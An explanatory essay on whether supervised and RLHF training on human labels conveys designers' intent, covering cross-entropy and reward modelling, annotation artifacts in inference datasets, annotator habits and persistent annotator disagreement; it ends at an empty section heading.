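# Does training on human labels transmit human intent to AI models?

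## Training on human labels and what it is assumed to achieve

In supervised learning, a machine learning model learns a task from examples that come with answers, usually supplied by people. Suppose a company wants software that flags urgent messages in its customer-service inbox. It writes a page of instructions and hires annotators, the people who label, rank or write examples for training, to mark several thousand old emails "urgent" or "not urgent". A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match these labels as closely as possible. Once trained, the model gives each incoming email a probability of being urgent, and the company answers the emails with the highest probabilities first.

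The company wanted the marks so that customers in real trouble would get a fast reply, including customers who will write next year about a product that does not exist yet. Intent here means what the people who commission or write the labels want the model to do, including on inputs that nobody labelled. Much of machine learning relies on the assumption that training on labels transmits this intent to the model. What has a model learned once it reproduces the labels?

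### The usual test

*Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of supervised learning. Pairs of an input and a label come independently from one unknown probability distribution, and the goal is a classifier with the smallest possible average loss over that distribution. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is.

Engineers can only estimate that average, because the distribution includes emails that have not arrived yet. They shuffle the labelled examples, train on most of them and measure the error on the rest, called the test set. For example, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) split 10,000 small photographs 80/20 in *Same Target, Different Basins*, a study of how image classifiers learn from annotators who disagree.

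A random split is a good check on whether a model has merely memorised its training examples. It is a poor check on most other things, because the shuffle gives both parts the same customers, the same months, the same annotators and the same instructions. If the annotators tended to mark anything in capital letters as urgent, the test labels contain that habit too, and a model that has absorbed it scores higher for having done so. (Researchers call a pattern that the collection process leaves in the data, and that predicts the label without being part of the task, an annotation artifact.)

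Data from a different source or from different conditions is out-of-distribution. For the inbox, this could mean emails from a new country or from the week after a product recall. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also run their classifiers on two outside image collections, one of house numbers, to see how uncertain the classifiers become. A house number belongs to none of the ten kinds of object these classifiers were trained to identify, but they still return a probability for each kind.

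### What cross-entropy guarantees

The loss that most classifiers minimise is cross-entropy. If annotators choose label k for some input with frequency pₖ, and the model gives that label probability qₖ, the cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Take one email that ten annotators have read. Seven marked it urgent and three did not. If the model predicts "urgent" with probability q, its average loss over the ten votes is

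L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, and the loss rises on either side of that point. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and 1.39 at q = 0.99, where the model gives 99% probability to a label that three in ten annotators rejected.

The result holds for any number of labels. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, write the cross-entropy as a sum:

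H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the annotators' votes, which measures how divided they are and does not depend on the model. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the loss is lowest exactly when they match.

Training on single votes, one at a time, has the same result. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that the expected loss is identical and that its average slope with respect to the model's raw scores is q − p. Training moves the scores down that slope, so the average push on them is p − q. In the inbox example, each "urgent" vote pushes the score up by 1 − q and each "not urgent" vote pushes it down by q. At q = 0.7, seven upward pushes of 0.3 cancel three downward pushes of 0.7, leaving the score unchanged.

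Most projects discard the ten individual votes before training. Singh and colleagues point out that the standard pipeline takes the majority vote and keeps it as the single gold label for each example. The email is then labeled urgent, and the prediction with the lowest loss becomes 1.

The guarantee is useful within its limits. A sufficiently flexible model that reaches the minimum of its loss will output the label frequencies for its training inputs. With enough examples, it will also closely approximate those frequencies on new inputs from the same distribution, and a random test set can be used to measure how closely. That may be all the company needs if its inbox changes slowly.

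But intent does not appear in the formula, and only p comes from people. A frequency of 0.7 can mean that the email is a borderline case, that three annotators misread the instructions, or that the team holds two different ideas of what "urgent" means, and the loss is the same in every case. Designers also do not always want the model to output p. *Causality Detection using Multiple Annotation Decisions* (2022) deals with sentences on which experts sometimes disagreed, and it derives the same minimum, with the best prediction moving away from 1 as agreement falls. The paper treats this as a defect. It aims for outputs close to a single true answer, so it treats the conflicting votes as noise and changes the loss. Singh and colleagues argue the opposite, that where people legitimately disagree, the spread of votes is the correct target. The mathematics cannot settle which target is right,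 because that depends on what the disagreement means.

The guarantee also does not cover unfamiliar inputs. Two decision rules that agree on every email the old inbox could produce have the same expected loss, even if one responds to signs of a customer in trouble and the other to a phrase that happens to accompany trouble in that inbox. Their decisions differ only on emails from somewhere else. Researchers call the second kind of rule, which scores well until conditions change, a shortcut.

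### From labels to assistants

Companies also train chatbots on human judgements, but the process has more steps. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions up to September 2026) shows a pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with text about senators, gambling legislation and unrelated calendar facts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such a model into one that answers questions. The classic method has three stages.

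The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the pretrained model further to reproduce them. The loss is still cross-entropy, now applied to each token of the answer, so it is still lowest when the model's probability for each next token matches how often the annotators would write that token at that point.

Next comes the reward model. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is a preference comparison. A separate model then learns to give any answer a score r, such that the scores predict the choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

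P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. For each comparison the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is cross-entropy again with the annotator's choice as the label. If seven annotators in ten prefer A, the best gap between the two scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

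*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry as a modelling assumption. The assumption is quite strong, because it gives each answer a single hidden score that holds for all judges. If 70% of judges prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then under the formula about 84% must prefer A to C, but real annotators' preferences need not fit this pattern.

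In the last stage the fine-tuned model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Left unchecked, this would carry it into kinds of text on which the reward model never trained and where its scores mean little. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

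maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model as it stood before this stage. The number β sets how much drift costs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact solution, which in this notation is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal trained model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Unlike in the earlier stages, the result need not match how often people chose each answer. Take two answers that the starting model finds equally likely, with the 7-to-3 preference from above. At β = 1, the trained model produces the preferred answer 7 times for every 3 times it produces the other, which is the annotators' own ratio. If an engineer sets β to 0.1 instead, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, so a moderate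 majority among annotators becomes a near-certainty in the model.

### InstructGPT

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's scores in place of human labels.

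Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues split the data by user, so no customer in the test set had contributed to training, which made the test stricter than a random split would have been. The model also showed signs of learning beyond the labelled examples. Over 96% of the data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, though it often replied in English to requests in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure these abilities systematically, and they hand-picked the prompts they show, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

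The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The reward models' accuracy was similar. In a cross-validation experiment, they predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. To save money, most comparisons were given to only one annotator, so for most pairs of answers nobody knows whether another annotator would have chosen differently.

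It is harder to say whose intent these choices express. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts. The annotators never met them and could not see what the answers were for, so they had to infer what each customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have inferred wrongly. The researchers' own priorities also shaped the labels. They told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers really cared about. They therefore knew that the training labels did not quite represent what they wanted.

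### Human labels in 2026

Developers still use the three stages, but people now supply less of the data. According to Lambert, text written by stronger models has largely replaced human-written example answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million mostly machine-written examples, whereas InstructGPT had used thousands of human-written ones. Developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. This method takes a growing share of the computing power.

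Whether preference labels need to come from people is more disputed. A single human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that AI judgements work about as well, yet the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. People also write many of the prompts, set the most difficult tasks and establish the correct answers used to measure progress. Elsewhere they influence training indirectly, through written principles that an AI model applies when it grades answers.

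### What has to be true

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind training on preference data: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Many comparisons between a plainly good response and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions.

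Training on human labels transmits intent only if three assumptions hold. First, the labels must express that intent, which requires that the instructions said what the company wanted, the annotators understood them, and the labels reflect that understanding rather than the pace of work or a handy rule of thumb. Second, one label must be able to represent many people's judgments. If 70% of annotators call an email urgent, a single "urgent" label leaves out the judgment of the other 30%. Third, a model that matches the labels must have learned the rule its designers intended, which would keep working when conditions change. This last assumption is the hardest to check from inside a project, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and so doesn't show how the model performs under different conditions.

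## How instructions and working habits leave cues in labelled data

Much of the evidence on whether labels convey what a dataset's designers wanted comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is true, contradiction means it is definitely false, and neutral means it could be either. The designers want a model that compares the meanings of the two sentences, so a rule that ignores the premise cannot be what they intended.

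For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of such pairs and paid people to write them. About 2,500 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, received photo captions without the photos. For each caption they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The resulting dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. Annotators therefore wrote a sentence to fit a given label, whereas in the inbox example they chose a label for a given email. The labels were good by the usual measure, which is agreement between annotators. For a tenth of the pairs, four more annotators chose a label independently, and in 98% of these cases at least three of the five votes agreed.

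*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with 387 annotators and premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs and two test sets. The "matched" set uses the five genres found in the training data, and the "mismatched" set uses the other five.

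### A classifier without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. FastText treats a sentence as a collection of words and two-word sequences. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with about 35% for the same guessing strategy. The change of genre made little difference, which suggests the cues came more from the writing task than from the subject matter.

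One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral one adds that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them. All three follow the instructions. But annotators had many sentences to write, and they used the same few techniques again and again:

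- For entailment, they replaced specific nouns with general ones ("animal" for "dog", "instrument" for "guitar") and exact numbers with "some" or "at least".
- For neutral, they added an adjective such as "sad", a superlative, or a reason introduced by "because".
- For contradiction, they wrote "nobody", "no" or "never", or put people to sleep, since sleeping rules out almost any other activity. The word "cat" also pointed to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

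The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Some annotators seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

The instructions may have suggested some of these techniques. Bowman and colleagues' example caption was "Two dogs are running through a field." Their sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch." The first answer drops the number and replaces "dogs" with "animals" and "a field" with "outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment in the data. The second answer adds a purpose, as many neutral hypotheses do.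 Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the annotators, but had no data collected without it for comparison.

They then tested models that read both sentences. They split each test set into an easy part, which the premise-free classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had labelled incorrectly. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the best NLI models of the time.

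| Model | SNLI: all | SNLI: easy | SNLI: hard | MultiNLI matched: all | MultiNLI matched: easy | MultiNLI matched: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The drop of more than 20 points from the easy part to the hard part supports this conclusion, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. But DIIN is right on 72.7% of the SNLI examples that the premise-free classifier always gets wrong, so it probably uses the premise a good deal too.

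### When a cue counts as an artifact

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Suppose there are 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, and "nobody" occurs in 12 of them, 10 of which are contradictions. The ratio is (10/300) / (12/300 × 1/3) = 2.5, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.92. A word unrelated to the label would have a PMI of 0, and the maximum with three equally common labels is log 3, or 1.10. A word that occurs only once always reaches that maximum. The researchers added 100 to every count to stop such words from topping the list.

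A high PMI does not by itself make a word an artifact. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but would not do so in ideal data for the task, so whether a feature counts as one depends on what the designers want. For example, some film reviews in a standard sentiment dataset contain a score such as 8/10. A cinema chain that only wants to know whether people liked a film would be happy for a model to use the score, but a researcher testing whether a model can understand the prose would not. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed the scores in 100 reviews, writing 1 in the positive ones and 10 in the negative ones, 38% of their model's predictions flipped.

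Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single word should predict the label in any language-understanding task, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This view fits NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, better than it fits sentiment analysis, where "superb" predicts a positive label because it expresses the praise that the label is meant to record.

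### Balancing the cues in an argument task

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task whose cues could be cancelled out. A model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% in its best run, three points below the average for people without training in the task. That score seemed too high for a model with 1,210 training examples and no obvious source for the knowledge the arguments require.

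Niven and Kao measured each cue in three ways. Its applicability is the number of arguments in which it occurs in only one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those arguments in which that warrant is correct. Its coverage is its applicability divided by the total number of arguments.

If "not" occurs in exactly one of the two warrants in 64 out of 100 arguments, its applicability is 64 and its coverage is 0.64. If the warrant with "not" is correct in 39 of those 64, its productivity is 39/64, or 0.61. In the full dataset, "not" has the same coverage and productivity. Someone who always picked the warrant with "not" in those 64 arguments, and guessed at random in the other 36, would get about 57 of the 100 right.

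That is far short of 77%, and in the test set the productivity of "not" is only 0.52. BERT must have combined many cues, some of them subtler than "not". When Niven and Kao trained it on the warrants alone, without the claims and reasons, it had no argument to judge but still reached 71% in its best run.

Niven and Kao then balanced the cues by adding a copy of each argument with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every word in the warrants now occurs equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT averaged 50% on this version, with a best run of 53%, which is no better than guessing. Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The balanced test supports that for BERT on this small dataset, but it doesn't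 show what a larger model or more data would achieve.

### The habits of individual annotators

A few people often write most of a dataset, so a model can learn their personal habits as well as the habits annotators share. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran three experiments on MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (5,457 questions by 84 annotators) and CommonsenseQA (11,096 questions by 132 annotators).

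They first added a code to each example identifying its annotator. Who wrote an example should not affect its answer, but with the code, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was small enough to be due to chance.

Next they removed the codes and trained BERT to recognise the five most productive annotators from their writing. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA annotators, and 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA. For MultiNLI, its scores were below 0.5.

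The last experiment tested BERT on examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues held out five groups of five less productive annotators and compared the results with those on random test sets of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups, though the largest loss was measured on only about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain. Results on the other datasets were mixed, ranging from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5 on CommonsenseQA, and from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 2.5 on MultiNLI.

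Geva and colleagues tested whether some annotators simply write harder questions. They held out the most productive annotators one at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. This should have helped little if the questions were just hard, but accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely changed on MultiNLI, which is much larger and whose annotators shared the work more evenly. Those differences may have diluted individual habits, but they would not dilute habits that most annotators share, such as writing "never" for contradiction.

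A random test split hides this problem, so Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and test data. InstructGPT's reward models lost little accuracy on annotators whose labels were not used in training, but those annotators ranked model-written answers, so their writing style could not affect the text.

### Patterns that begin in the instructions

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, trace some of annotators' shared habits to the people who commission the data. They studied the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, and identified the most common word pattern among each dataset's sample questions. On average, 73% of the samples followed this pattern, as did about 60% of the questions that annotators then wrote. For a set of questions about how long events last, all three samples used the words "how long",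 as did 88% of the collected questions, although there are many other ways to ask about duration.

To test whether the pattern was simply the natural way to phrase such questions, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students in language processing write questions from instructions with and without samples. The share of duration questions using "how long" was 68% with samples and 38% without. In a second task, the share of questions using "What is the name" was 32% with samples and 8% without. The group was small, but the differences are large. Providing more samples doesn't reliably prevent the problem. The instructions for one dataset contained 18 samples, 72% of which followed the main pattern, and annotators used that pattern in 85% of the training data.

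These patterns also affect what models learn. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model T5 only on questions that followed the pattern, then tested them on questions that did and did not. On the six tasks both sizes attempted, the smaller model averaged 52.6 points out of 100 on questions that followed the pattern and 44.0 on the others. The larger model averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions cut the larger model's gap to about one point. Size did not help another model, BART, in the same way. Both versions still scored about five points lower outside the pattern after training on all the questions.

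The annotators in these projects did what they were asked. The designers wanted questions about duration in general, but they showed only one way of asking, and nobody told the annotators that the exact wording didn't matter. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, likewise attributes many such problems to task design and incomplete instructions.

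### Whether full models use the cues

A classifier that scores well without the premise shows that the hypotheses contain cues to the label, but a model that receives the premise may still use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a premise-free classifier had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became correct, leaving the misleading cues in the hypothesis. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, often followed the new premise, even though it had been trained on data full of artifacts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the test to more tasks and datasets and finds that some models do rely on part of the input even when they receive all of it, depending on the task and the data.

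*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), the most detailed recent audit, tests both whether the data contain a cue and whether a classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read 5,000 MultiNLI examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that tests for the pattern. From 625 proposals, they selected ten patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. They then used GPT-4o to edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how much a classifier's prediction changed.

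BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Eight years after Gururangan and colleagues reported similar cues, negation in the hypothesis was still a cue for contradiction, and a hypothesis much longer than its premise was still a cue for neutral. The strongest statistical association was between contradiction and pairs with a word such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis. These pairs had about ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, but neither model showed a reliable dependence on the pattern, which occurs in only 1% of contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 word patterns in sentiment data, and none passed as a cue that the model exploited.

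These results are better evidence of what models use than PMI is, but the edits are imperfect. In a check of 100 edits, six had changed the correct label. Edits also often remove several cues at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each cue. The method misses anything that a line of code cannot express, such as tone. Ravuru and Srivastava also found surface cues in RewardBench 2, a collection of preference data, where apologetic refusals strongly predicted one side of the comparison in the safety questions. They did not test whether any reward model relies on these cues.

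### Attempts to remove the cues

Gururangan and colleagues point out that an artifact does not make any single label wrong. A dog is an animal, and a model should learn that. The problem is the mix of examples, and deleting those with artifacts can skew the mix in a new way. If someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue against contradiction. Paullada and colleagues describe a similar outcome in visual question answering, where researchers rearranged a dataset to defeat its cues and the new version had spurious cues of its own. They also report that training on automatically filtered data has improved results on out-of-distribution tests, so filtering can help even if some cues remain.

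Others have tried to change how people write the examples. Gardner and colleagues suggest showing annotators pictures instead of text, or giving them random words to include, so they have less wording to copy. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had annotators try to fool a model. An annotator received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the prediction was right, the annotator tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people checked the sentences that had fooled the model. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and started another round, completing three in all. This method discourages familiar cues, because a cue the model has already learned doesn't help an annotator fool it.

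The old cues stopped working on the three new test sets, where a premise-free model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33%, no better than the 33% expected from guessing. But a premise-free model trained on the new data itself scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%, so the competition had left some cues in place or produced new ones. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses. In the last two rounds, a model given the passages scored only about one point higher than one without them. They attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the test sets, which contain only examples that had fooled a strong model.

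Better models have narrowed the gap on older tests, whether or not they were trained on adversarial data. On the hard part of SNLI, where DIIN had scored 72.7%, RoBERTa scored 84.5% without adversarial training data and 84.7% with it.

Data written by models contains such cues too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), GPT-4, Llama 2 and two other language models wrote hypotheses in place of human annotators. In a later study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier was trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses without their premises. It scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses. GPT-4 had apparently used many of the same cues as the annotators, and more consistently. The task may lead any writer, human or model, to use these cues, or SNLI may have been in GPT-4's pretraining data. The 2024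 experiment was meant to include models with public training data, which would have made it possible to check for SNLI, but in early trials those models could not write accurate entailed hypotheses.

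## What happens to disagreement when one label is kept

Most projects settle a split like the seven-to-three vote in the inbox example by keeping only the majority label. Voting works well if every email has a right answer and annotators miss it independently of one another. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, for example, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. But extra votes do not correct a mistake that most annotators share. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that agreement between annotators is weak evidence of their accuracy, because two people who make the same mistake also agree.

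### Weighting annotators by their errors

A vote also counts careful and careless annotators equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an alternative for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their model assumes that each item has one true category k, which occurs with frequency πₖ. Each annotator j has a personal set of error rates, θⱼ(k, l), the probability of answering l when the truth is k. If annotator j gives the label yⱼ, Bayes's rule yields

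P(truth = k | labels) ∝ πₖ · ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yⱼ)

Passonneau and Carpenter give a small example whose numbers can be applied to the inbox. Suppose 20% of emails are truly urgent and three annotators label one email.

| Annotator | Marks truly urgent emails "urgent" | Marks other emails "urgent" | Label for this email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | urgent |
| B | 65% | 30% | urgent |
| C | 90% | 20% | not urgent |

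The score for "urgent" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the score for "not urgent" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing the first score by the sum of both gives an 11% probability that the email is urgent, although the vote was two to one for "urgent". The probability is low because most emails are not urgent, A and B often label non-urgent emails as urgent, and C rarely misses an urgent one.

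Nobody needs to know the error rates in advance. The algorithm starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. An annotator who marks 90% of emails urgent regardless of content has no effect on the result, because they are as likely to mark a non-urgent email urgent as an urgent one. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowdsourced labels per occurrence. Most of the resulting labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as data collected by the conventional method.

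That certainty depends on there being one true category. If three members of a ten-person team think billing complaints are urgent and seven do not, the model will tend to treat the three as biased and correct for their view as if it were an error.

### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement in natural language inference is noise around a true answer. For each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, they asked 50 people to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After they removed unreliable annotators and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 answers each.

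If people differ only through noise, their answers should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. If they understand a pair in two different ways, the answers may have two peaks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held out ten answers per pair and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several to the rest. For most pairs, the two models predicted the held-out answers about equally well. Where they differed, the mixture was nearly always better, so the extra peaks were not due to chance in who had answered. The disagreements also persisted when annotators saw more or less context.

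In 2022, Barbara Plank coined the term "human label variation" for disagreement among careful annotators that persists when more labels are collected. The additional labels only measure the split more precisely.

### One hundred labels per example

ChaosNLI is the largest test of keeping one label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal built this dataset for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 existing examples. They could not use agreement to check the quality of the work, because they wanted to measure disagreement, so they prepared check examples on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. New annotators had to label five easy ones without a mistake, and 39.9% failed this test for the SNLI and MultiNLI data. The rest practised on 10 to 12 more, and about a tenth of their later work was further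 checks. The researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%, or who got four in a row wrong.

The new majority differed from the old gold label in 24.97% of the SNLI examples and 31.77% of the MultiNLI examples. Nie and colleagues had picked examples on which only three of the original five votes agreed, so these figures do not describe the datasets as a whole. The changed labels amount to 3.78% and 5.08% of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 examples each. These are minimums because nobody relabelled the remaining examples, though those probably contain far less disagreement. In a pilot with 100 SNLI examples on which all five original votes agreed, the average entropy of 50 new labels per example was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI.

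Two of the SNLI examples show what a gold label can hide. One premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The other describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. In both cases, the original vote was three to two for entailment. The 100 new votes split 50/50 between entailment and neutral for the parachute, and 93 to 7 in favour of neutral for the headphones. With natural logarithms, the entropies are:

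- parachute: −0.5 log 0.5 − 0.5 log 0.5 = 0.69
- headphones: −0.93 log 0.93 − 0.07 log 0.07 = 0.25

A single gold label has an entropy of 0, so both examples appeared certain in the original data. In fact, people were evenly split on the parachute example, and a clear majority disagreed with the gold label on the headphones example. One reason a minority answer can become the gold label is that one of SNLI's five votes came from the hypothesis's own writer, so only two of the other four voters had to agree with the writer. If 7% of people choose entailment, at least two out of four will do so about 3% of the time, which is often enough to matter in a set of 10,000 examples.

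The seven votes for entailment may be mistakes, since ChaosNLI's annotators were only about 92% accurate on the check examples, but errors at that rate cannot explain a 50/50 split.

Nie and colleagues then sorted the examples by entropy and tested BERT, RoBERTa and other language models of the time. Accuracy was about 90% on the examples where annotators agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least, with most models below 60% on the latter and some worse than a simple guessing baseline. Many of the remaining errors on these benchmarks are therefore on examples with no clear human answer, where a higher score may only mean that a model is better at guessing which label got a few more votes.

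The models' probabilities did not match the split in the votes either. Nie and colleagues measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On the MultiNLI examples, every model was about 0.31 from the human distribution, and giving each label a probability of one third produced a distance of 0.30. The votes of two separate groups of 100 people were only 0.07 apart.

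### Why annotators disagree

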